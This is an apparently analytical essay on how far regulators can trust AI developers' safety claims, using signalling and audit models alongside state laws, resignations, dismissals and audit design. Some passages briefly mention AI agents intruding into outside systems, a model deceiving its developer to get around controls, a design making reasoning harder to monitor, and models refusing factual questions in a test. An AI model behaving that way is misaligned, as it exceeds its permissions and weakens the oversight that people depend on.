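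A safety team reporting to a manager who shares its aims may therefore communicate better in conversation than through a form. A developer reporting to a regulator has a larger bias, so the usual system card format makes sense there, with a verbal rating backed by test scores. The format's value depends most on whether the scores track the danger. Bertomeu also finds that speakers with a larger bias prefer stricter adherence to their internal standard, because it spares them the penalties of exaggerating, even though hearers learn less. A company's support for strict reporting against its own standards is therefore weak evidence of candour.

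### What state laws punish

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both fine large AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for false statements about catastrophic risk. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and California's penalty clause is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

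| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | since January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
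| Who can sue for the fine | attorney general only | attorney general only |
| Whistleblower section | yes | no |

Both laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and they can be fined for not following them. They are therefore judged partly against a document that they write and can change, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

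The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore applies to sincere but unreasonable optimism as well as deliberate lies. But a developer whose tests are weak and whose risk ratings rest on judgement can usually argue credibly that its view was reasonable.

The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents are mostly cases in which someone has already died or been injured. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Australian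 Medicare portal probably fits none of these categories, so a developer would probably not have to report a similar case in California.

Incident reports also go to the government, not the public, and both states exempt them from public records requests. California's first annual summary, with anonymized and combined figures, is due in 2027.

Legislators in both states cut the fines before finalizing the laws. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that amendments in California lowered the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts New York's original maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

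In Kartik's model a bigger lie always costs more, but if fines are capped, a developer that already faces the maximum can exaggerate further without paying more. Bertomeu cites a 2026 analysis by Caskey in which limited penalties can lead speakers with the worst news to all make the same claim, so hearers can no longer tell which models are most dangerous.

California's whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's disclosure rules. Amendments removed contractors from this protection. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates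 to anyone who reports a problem. Older California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, but this doesn't extend to dangers that are lawful.

In the online discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one contributor objects that banning misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This objection is somewhat reasonable for interviews and essays, where companies can legally stay silent. It is weaker for system cards, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and they risk the same fine for failing to do so as for making misleading statements.

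### What investors can claim

Developers that sell shares to the public face much larger penalties. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their losses, up to the offering price. If a company raised $50 billion and those shares lost a tenth of their value when a false safety claim was exposed, investors could claim $5 billion, or 5,000 times California's maximum fine.

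A separate federal rule, Rule 10b-5, can apply to false statements outside the registration document, including those in a system card that investors rely on. It also covers private share sales, but investors must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

Securities law is a better check on factual claims than on opinions, and a rating of "very low" risk is largely an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

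These penalties also depend on investors' losses, not the public's. A false statement about a danger to the public might hardly affect the share price. If it wouldn't matter to a reasonable investor, it isn't material and investors have no claim.

### Comparing the fines with the gain

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals roughly eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine equals about 23 minutes.

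The gain from a lie is the extra profit from whatever the lie makes possible, such as an earlier release or a lighter rule, not the company's whole revenue. Many false statements would bring a company nothing, but the gain doesn't have to be large to exceed these fines. A week's revenue at Anthropic's rate is about $1.3 billion. If a false claim let a company of that size release a model a week early, and the early release added profit equal to just 1% of the week's revenue, the lie would be worth $13 million. A $1 million fine alone wouldn't deter it, even if detection were certain. The rest of the deterrence would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and lost credibility.

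Detection is far from certain because someone must notice that the statement is false, investigators must show that it was unreasonable or made in bad faith, and the attorney general must decide to sue. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of detection, d, is 12.5%, and a $1 million fine deters only lies worth up to $125,000. In Kartik's model, where k = d × f, lowering the chance of detection has the same effect as lowering the fine by the same proportion. With b = 0.2, cutting d by three-quarters lowers k from 1 to 0.25 and makes the regulator's error variance about twelve times as large.

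California lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but requires them to keep the complete versions for five years. This gives investigators some help, though they still need a reason to ask for those versions and the power to obtain them. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill.

The grading mistake that Anthropic corrected in its Mythos 5 system card shows how low d can be. Readers had neither the logs nor the runs, so a company that kept quiet about the error would have had little to fear from them. Unless an employee spoke up, only an outsider with access to those records could have found it, and a higher fine would not have given anyone that access.

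## Reputation, rivals and insiders

Concern for its reputation might deter a developer from making false safety claims when fines are too small to do so. Regulators and customers who catch a developer lying may ignore its claims for years.

### When a good name is worth more than a lie

Suppose a developer makes a safety claim in every period and gains v whenever hearers believe it. It values a gain one period away at δ times the same gain today, where δ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. If hearers who discover a lie never believe the developer again, it loses δv in the next period, δ²v in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to δv ÷ (1 − δ). With g again as the gain from a lie and d as the chance that someone exposes it, honesty pays when

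g ≤ d × δv ÷ (1 − δ).

Let v be 1 and δ be 0.9. The future is then worth 9, so a developer that would gain 10 from a lie does better by lying, even if exposure is certain. For the developer to stay honest, δ would have to be at least 0.91 if exposure were certain, and at least 0.99 if only one lie in ten were exposed.

The threat of exposure is weaker when exposure comes later. A five-period delay shrinks the loss from 9 to 5.3. Competition also weakens the threat. If there is a 10% chance in each period that a rival makes the developer irrelevant, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the value of the future falls to 4.3.

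In the last period of a game, a player has no future in which a good reputation would help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues call the present stage of AI development "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to insider.gr's Greek report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. A company that thinks the decisive years have arrived has less reason to protect its future credibility.

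### Building credibility in order to spend it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies a hearer who doesn't know whether a speaker is a friend or an opponent. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This can sustain long relationships without binding contracts, but it also gives an opponent a reason to tell the truth for a while, so that the hearer will believe an important lie later. Sobel works out when an opponent gains by sacrificing its reputation to tell that lie.

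In the example above, if exposure is certain and the future is worth 9, a purely selfish developer tells the truth whenever a lie would gain it less than 9. A track record of fifty accurate claims, each of which offered a gain of 1 from lying, is therefore just as likely from a selfish developer as from a conscientious one. The record may show that the developer's tests are good, but it is no evidence that the developer would be honest when a lie would gain it 10.

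A track record is evidence of honesty about important matters only if it includes times when honesty went against the speaker's interests. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably one of those times, and it should count for more than years of accurate scores on routine tests.

### Why honest advisers may shade the truth

Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend the policy against her own judgement, and the policymaker then can't rely on her recommendation even when she means it.

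The same model applies to an adviser who tells a regulator whether an AI model is safe. Suppose her tests are right 90% of the time and half of all models are safe. Half of advisers want what the regulator wants, and the other half are biased and always say "safe". After each decision, everyone learns whether the model was safe. If unbiased advisers report what they find, the regulator's opinion of an adviser changes as follows.

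| Adviser's verdict | What turns out to be true | Regulator's belief that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| "dangerous" | either | 50% → 100% |
| "safe" | safe | 50% → 47% |
| "safe" | dangerous | 50% → 9% |

Saying "safe" damages the adviser's reputation even when she is right, because biased advisers say it every time. Under Morris's formulas, an unbiased adviser whose tests show that a model is safe does better by calling it dangerous once later decisions matter to her about 14 times as much as the present one. Morris proves that if unbiased advisers care enough about their reputations, the regulator learns nothing from the advice in any equilibrium.

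In this model, reputation also restrains biased advisers for a time and helps the regulator identify them. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the distortion, depending on the model's parameter values.

The direction of the distortion depends on what the audience suspects. An evaluator who seems close to the industry can gain by finding faults, while one who seems to want AI development stopped can gain by declaring a model safe. An unpopular opinion is not a reliable sign of honesty either, since Chen and Ishida (2014) identify circumstances in which unbiased experts take an unpopular position to improve their reputations.

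### Why rare disasters give reputation little to work on

Morris assumes that the truth comes out after every decision. This is roughly right for a claim that a model rarely deletes files, because customers test that claim every day, but badly wrong for claims about catastrophes.

In the earlier example, the developer puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand when it is really one in fifty. If these are yearly figures, the chance of five years without a disaster is 99.5% by the developer's figure and 90.4% by the true one. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would, after five years without a disaster, give the false one a 52% chance of being right.

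If only a disaster can expose the lie, the chance of exposure is 2% a year. With v at 1 and δ at 0.9, the expected loss of reputation falls from 9 to about 1.5. The disaster might also bankrupt the company, in which case its reputation would no longer matter to it. Smaller incidents can give hearers earlier evidence, but only if someone discovers and reports them.

### Promises that change before they fall due

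People can hold a developer to a promise more easily than to a risk estimate, as long as the developer doesn't change the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision against the company.

A developer that promises to pause gives up nothing until it has to pause, so one that plans to exploit its reputation would make the promise early and withdraw it before the test. But an honest developer could also change its mind, because a less careful rival may take its place if it stops alone. We can't tell from Anthropic's withdrawal which kind of developer it is, but the withdrawal does show that hearers shouldn't count on such a promise once rivals are close.

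On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access to assess safety. The pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its White House pledge and did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the pledge but not Altman's promise, and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Altman's promise of "employee level" access was specific enough for outsiders to notice the difference within about nine weeks. If he had promised only "meaningful access", nobody could have shown that the pilot fell short.

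### What a second speaker adds

A hearer who can't rely on a speaker's reputation can ask somebody else. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to the interval model. Both experts know the state, and the hearer consults them one after the other.

Consulting two experts instead of one always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. For example, when one developer exaggerates its industry's safety a little, another developer that also wants more freedom has no reason to correct it.

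A simple rule shows why opposition is useful. Suppose a developer wants an action 0.1 above a model's true safety, a critic wants one 0.1 below it, and both know the truth. The regulator commits to using the developer's figure unless the critic names one at least 0.2 lower.

If the true level is 0.6, the critic wants an action of 0.5 and the developer wants 0.7. If the developer reports 0.6, the critic can only bring the action down to 0.4 or less. That is no closer to 0.5 than 0.6 is, so he gains nothing by objecting. If the developer reports 0.7, the critic can answer 0.5 and get what he wants. The developer would have done better by reporting 0.6.

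The rule fails for the most dangerous models. When a claim is below 0.2, the critic has no room to name a figure 0.2 lower, so nothing in the rule deters developers in that range from exaggerating. Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium of a single exchange reveals everything, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

Results also depend on how the hearer asks. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that two experts biased in the same direction can reveal everything if they report simultaneously. The hearer believes the less favourable report, so neither expert alone can push the hearer's action up.

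This works only if the experts don't coordinate. If each wants an action 0.1 too high and both add 0.1 to the truth, they get what they want, and neither gains by giving a lower figure. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even when he is at least as biased as the first. In that model, the hearer does better with equally biased experts than with experts biased in opposite directions, and can gain by committing to be somewhat unpredictable.

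All these arguments assume that the second speaker knows the facts. Most critics of AI developers have never seen the unreleased models or internal logs they would need to correct an exaggeration.

### Asking each speaker about a different subject

Two experts can be more useful still when the hearer needs to know several things. Battaglini (2002) proves in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that the hearer can generally learn all of them from more than one expert, however large the conflicts of interest.

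Ambrus and Takahashi explain the method with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. The policymaker sets education spending using the right-wing analyst's report and military spending using the left-wing analyst's, and healthcare gets the rest. Since the left-wing analyst can't influence the education budget, he has no reason to distort the balance between the military and healthcare.

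A regulator could ask a company that sells cybersecurity tools about biological risk, and ask a company that sells drug-research tools about hacking. But this would not remove a bias that both companies share, such as a wish for lighter regulation of every kind.

Ambrus and Takahashi also find a weakness in the method. Spending can't be negative, so the two reports may add up to more than the whole budget. The policymaker then knows somebody lied but not who, so her response has to deter both analysts. If their biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no response deters both for every state, and full revelation is impossible. It remains possible if the two biases together are no larger than half the greatest distance between any two states.

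Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea on 492 students at National Taiwan University. A computer drew one of four equally likely states, which combined left or right with up or down. One or two speakers saw the state and each recommended an action. The hearer earned most by choosing the action that matched the state, but the speakers preferred different actions. Each group of participants played 50 rounds.

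In theory, hearers should identify the state half the time with one speaker and every time with two, because in equilibrium one of the two speakers truthfully reveals left or right and the other reveals up or down. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results from the last 30 rounds.

| Version of the game | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|
| In some states, a speaker gains from honesty only if the other speaker is honest | 39% | 48% |
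| Each speaker always gains from honesty on one dimension | 45% | 73% |
| Payoffs as in the top row, but each speaker can mention only one dimension | not tested | 84% |

When speakers could talk about everything, adding a second speaker helped, but much less than the theory predicts. In a state where the first speaker's honesty depended on the second's, the first recommended his own favourite action 47% of the time. Hearers who received conflicting recommendations often failed to punish this. Limiting each speaker to one dimension removed the conflicts and almost doubled the hearers' accuracy compared with the first two-speaker game.

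Lai and colleagues also removed one state, so that two reports could contradict each other, as in the budget example. On a slightly different measure, success then fell from 84% to 50%. They cite an experiment by Vespa and Wilson with many more possible states, in which speakers exaggerated and hearers usually learned only part of the truth. A regulator who consults several developers should therefore ask each a narrow question instead of inviting general submissions.

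### When rival developers agree, and when they test each other

Competing developers share some biases but have opposing interests on other questions. All of them gain if regulators think advanced models are safe in general, so a joint assurance of this is only slightly stronger evidence than an assurance from one developer. But each developer can gain customers if a rival's model looks unsafe.

Joint warnings are more informative than joint assurances. In July 2026, leading figures from rival companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr reports that they included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement said that society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition makes it hard for companies to slow down alone.

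Companies that want to release models quickly have reason not to call for an option to slow down, which makes the call more believable when they do. But it may also partly serve their interests. A slowdown that binds everyone could protect today's leaders from newer rivals, and a warning about a technology's power also advertises it. The call also did not oblige any signatory to slow down.

A rival with access to a model is closer to the informed critic that the theory requires. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the model itself. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused many factual questions in a test of how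 often models invent answers.

Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. But if either company can end a testing arrangement, both have a reason to be lenient. Suppose a harsh report would gain a company 5 in new business, but its rival would retaliate with harsh reports that cost the company 1 in every later period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, those later losses have a present value of 9, so the company would be lenient. The patience that makes a developer protect its reputation can therefore also make rival testers lenient with each other. Tests of released models also don't show what those models did inside the company during training.

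### What a resignation tells outsiders

Employees know more than rivals do, and their warnings are often against their financial interest, because many own shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they receive any shares, and Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his equity vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

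Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. Someone who didn't believe this would give up the shares only if the attention was worth more to him, so the sacrifice is evidence that Coxon is sincere, but not that he is right. He was making a forecast, which outsiders can judge partly on public evidence, rather than revealing a hidden fact.

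More surprisingly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and said that the company has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Insider.gr reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. These statements don't contradict the company's "low" risk ratings, which concern models it has already built, but someone who read only the ratings could easily miss the difference.

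According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's job makes his criticism relevant to how far outsiders should trust system cards, but calling the culture broken doesn't show which statements in them are wrong.

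The number of people who speak out can be more informative than any one of them. Suppose each of a company's 3,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year if its conduct is sound, and a 4 in 1,000 chance if it is reckless. The chance of at least one such resignation is 95% at the sound company and almost 100% at the reckless one, so the news that somebody has resigned is only weak evidence of recklessness. If employees decided independently, ten resignations would be more than 100 times as likely at the reckless company. Real employees influence one another, so the true ratio is lower.

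More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed the July statement. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all employees at such companies, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Signing a statement is less of a sacrifice than resigning, but the number of signatures makes it hard to dismiss the concern as the view of a few unhappy people.

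### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, on 1 October 2026. Two of the three had helped investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the incident.

The researchers gave their accounts a week later, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was her access to an executive's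 email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, the company said all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

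The investigation reportedly began after a September article described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to see, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The researchers deny the leak and say they never received a written explanation.

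The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A leak of model designs would be serious at any developer. Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with METR, as Hindustan Times notes. Disappearing messages may conceal a leak, but security-conscious people also use them for innocent reasons. A company with a bad case would withhold the details, but so might one with a good case, to protect its secrets or the employees' privacy.

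In a letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three researchers asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed. thezvi objects that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement is almost no evidence of its sincerity. He argues that employees could be reassured only by a step that required a sacrifice or was credible for some other reason, and suggests clear rules on outside contact as an early test.

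The dismissals can discourage other employees from warning outsiders, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which contacts could get them dismissed. Suppose again that 80 of 100 models are safe, and that employees warn outsiders about 60% of dangerous models and never about safe ones. An outsider who hears no warning can then be 91% confident that the model is safe. If fear leads employees to warn about only 20% of dangerous models, that confidence should fall to 83%. California's whistleblower law offers limited help, because an employee's worry about a lawful model design may not meet its conditions.

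Wang fears that employees will also be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Under the terms of OpenAI's November pilot, Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, thezvi reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

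## Audits and the right to inspect

An auditor with access to a developer's unreleased models and internal records can check claims that critics and rivals have to take on trust. A developer that expects an inspection also has less reason to make false claims, even ones the auditor never checks. A regulator therefore doesn't have to inspect everything, but must decide which claims to check and how often.

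### Which claims need checking

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor who finances a firm's project. Only the firm knows how much the project earned, and an audit to prove the figure uses up some of the money. Before the project starts, the two sides agree on how much the firm will pay and in which cases it will be audited.

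Suppose the project can earn anything from 0 to 100. If the payment depended on an unaudited report, the firm would report whichever figure made the payment smallest. So the payment must be the same after every unaudited report, say 40. A firm that earns too little to pay 40 asks for an audit and then pays less. Townsend proved, under some assumptions about risk and the cost of audits, that the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when earnings are below a cut-off. Ordinary loans work this way, since lenders don't examine the books of borrowers who repay in full.

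The audits target reports of low earnings because a firm gains by claiming to have earned little. An AI developer instead gains by claiming that its model is safe, so a regulator should audit claims of safety and can usually accept admissions of danger without checking them.

Townsend also found that auditing some low reports at random can be better than auditing all of them. In his example, a firm caught making a false report is left with nothing. If every low report is audited, this penalty is more than enough to deter lying, so the investor can save money by auditing slightly less often without giving the firm a reason to lie.

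Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out how such random audits should be arranged. Their tax collector doesn't know how much each person owns. He announces in advance what people must pay and how likely each report is to be audited. He can take no more than a person owns, even from a liar. In their example an audit costs him 1, and the best scheme is as follows.

| Reported wealth | Share of people | Payment if there is no audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
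|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | a quarter | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | a quarter | 2.2 | none | no audits |

A person with 3 keeps 0.8 if she reports it honestly. If she claims to have 2, she keeps 1 in the 80% of cases without an audit and nothing in the rest. If she claims to have 1, she keeps 2 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. Both lies average 0.8, so she gains nothing by lying. After paying for audits, the collector raises 1.1 per person. He would raise 1 if he never audited, because everyone would claim to have 1, and only 0.75 if he audited everybody.

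Border and Sobel prove that in every efficient scheme the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and that the collector never audits the highest report. An audit never leaves an honest person worse off. In the example, people who truthfully report 2 get all their money back if the collector audits them. The refund lets him ask for more at the start, which makes a false report of 2 less attractive to someone with 3. Honest people still prefer to be audited when everyone dislikes risk. Border and Sobel note that Mookherjee and P'ng analysed this case in 1986. A regulator could apply the idea by speeding up the next approval for any developer whose claims survive an audit.

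### How often to audit

Let p be the chance that the regulator audits a claim and q the chance that an audit exposes the claim if it is false. A developer that gets away with a false claim gains g. If an audit exposes the claim, the developer loses that gain and pays a fine F. A lie therefore brings, on average,

(1 − pq) × g − pq × F.

Honesty brings 0, so lying doesn't pay if this amount is zero or less. Rearranging gives

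p ≥ g ÷ [q × (F + g)].

With g = 10, F = 40 and q = 0.5, the regulator has to audit 10 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 40% of all claims. If the fine is only 1, the formula gives 182%, so no audit rate is high enough. Even a developer that was certain of an audit would expect to gain 4.5 from lying.

| Fine F, when g = 10 | Audit exposes 25% of false claims | Exposes 50% | Exposes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 40% | 21% |
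| 10 | impossible | 100% | 53% |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | 96% |

Better audits can therefore make up for small fines, but only if they happen before the developer has profited. After that, a developer caught lying keeps the gain and loses only the fine, so the condition becomes pqF ≥ g. In the earlier example of California's law, a false claim that let a company release a model a week early was worth $13 million, and the maximum fine was $1 million. Audits after the release could not deter that lie even if they exposed every false claim, but audits before the release could if they covered every release and exposed at least 93% of false claims.

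Poor audits also harm honest developers. Suppose an audit condemns a true claim with probability r. If the regulator audits just often enough to deter lying, an honest developer's expected loss from false alarms is g × r ÷ q. With r at 0.1 and q at 0.5, the loss is 2, a fifth of what the release is worth. Only more accurate audits reduce this loss. Changing the fine doesn't affect it, because a regulator who can impose a larger fine needs fewer audits.

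Evidence from taxation also suggests that thoroughness matters. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared face-to-face audits with cheaper audits by post. Face-to-face audits generally led people to report their taxes much more honestly afterwards, but audits by post sometimes made compliance worse. Perhaps people who are audited by post learn how little the tax office can see, and lower their estimate of q. An AI developer could likewise learn from a superficial audit how little its auditors can see.

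### When the regulator can't commit to auditing

The formula assumes that developers believe the regulator will carry out the audits. But if the threat works and every claim is true, audits find no false claims, and a regulator with a limited budget will want to skip them. Border and Sobel point out that their tax collector has reason to abandon his audit plan, since he already knows what an audit would show and would have to pay a rebate afterwards.

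Suppose again that 80 of 100 models are safe, with g = 10, F = 40 and q = 0.5. An audit lowers the regulator's payoff by 1, and stopping a dangerous release raises it by 20. She allows every model that its developer calls safe unless an audit shows that it is dangerous.

If all developers were honest, she would stop auditing. All 20 developers with dangerous models would then call them safe. An audit would now have a 10% chance of exposing a lie. That chance is worth 2 to her and an audit costs 1, so she would audit every claim. But if she audited every claim, developers would do better to be honest. Neither side can stick to one choice, so in equilibrium developers with dangerous models lie some of the time and she audits some of the time.

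The regulator will audit some assurances and skip others only if an audit's expected value equals its cost. This requires 10% of assurances to be false, because 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, so with 80 true assurances there are about 8.9 false ones. Developers with dangerous models will lie some of the time, but not always, only if their expected gain from lying is 0, which requires the regulator to audit 40% of assurances.

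| | False assurances | Audits | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator commits to auditing 40%, fine of 40 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Regulator can't commit, fine of 40 | 8.9 | 36 | 7.1 |
| Regulator can't commit, fine of 90 | 8.9 | 18 | 8.0 |

A regulator who can commit in advance to how often she audits carries out fewer audits than one who can't, and still stops all the lies. If she can't commit, a larger fine doesn't reduce the number of lies. It lets her audit less often, so slightly more of the dangerous models get through. Lies become rarer only if audits become cheaper or more accurate, or if she places more value on stopping dangerous releases. If stopping one were worth 100 to her, only 1.6 developers would lie on average.

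One way to commit to an audit policy is to let someone else make the audit decisions. In *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989), a government that can't bind itself to a policy delegates these decisions to a manager, whom it pays according to public totals. This achieves as much as full commitment would, and more than if the government kept the decisions and tied itself to the same totals. For AI, this is an argument for an inspectorate with its own budget and a required number of audits. Its funders should not judge it by how many lies it exposes, because if its audits deter every lie, there will be none to find.

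The collector in *Samurai Accountant* also has to convince honest people that he will spare them. Villagers may not believe that bandits will leave empty-handed after going to the trouble of searching a house. Similarly, developers may resist even a fair audit if they expect the auditor to use everything she finds against them, including findings unrelated to the claim she came to check.

With a fixed budget, whether audits deter lying can also depend on how many developers lie. Suppose the regulator can afford 34 audits, and 80 developers have safe models while 20 do not. If only the 80 call their models safe, she can audit 42% of assurances, which is enough to keep everyone honest. But if the other 20 also say "safe", she can audit only 34%, and they gain by lying. Both outcomes are equilibria, because each liar makes it less likely that the others will be audited. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial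 Agents* (2026) deals with this by choosing the audit policy that does best in the worst equilibrium. Here, that would mean paying for slightly more than 40 audits instead of slightly more than 32.

### Learning a lot from one check

Even when an audit takes place, it can't cover everything. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a listener who must accept or reject a request that depends on two facts but can check only one of them. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, turned this into a card game. The speaker gets two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and tells the listener what they are, truthfully or not. The listener sees one card and accepts or rejects the hand. She wants to accept only hands totaling at least 11, while the speaker always wants her to accept.

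| What the hearer does | Hands she judges correctly, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Rejects every hand | 45 |
| Checks a card at random and accepts if it is 6 or more | 61 |
| Checks the card that the speaker says is higher and accepts if it is 7 or more | 66 |

The last rule achieves the best result that Glazer and Rubinstein found possible. The hearer would learn nothing from a speaker who always wants the same verdict if she couldn't check what he said. Because she can, he has a reason to point to his better card, and his advice helps her judge five more hands correctly. She still accepts 12 bad hands, such as a 9 with a 1, and rejects three good ones, such as two 6s.

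One check is sometimes enough to reveal everything. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) gives the example of a firm that is hiring a programmer and can test either mathematics or coding, but not both. The same method would work for a developer that wants to maximize a regulator's estimate of its model's total safety across cybersecurity and biology.

Suppose the true levels are 0.6 for cybersecurity and 0.2 for biology. The regulator asks what share of the total comes from cybersecurity, and the honest answer is 75%. She then audits cybersecurity with 75% probability and biology with 25% probability. If she audits cybersecurity and finds 0.6, she can work out that biology must be 0.2.

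Suppose the developer falsely says the share is 50%. Half the time she audits cybersecurity, finds 0.6 and infers a total of 1.2. The other half she audits biology, finds 0.2 and infers a total of 0.4. Her estimates average 0.8, the true total. Every other false share gives the same average, so the developer gains nothing by lying.

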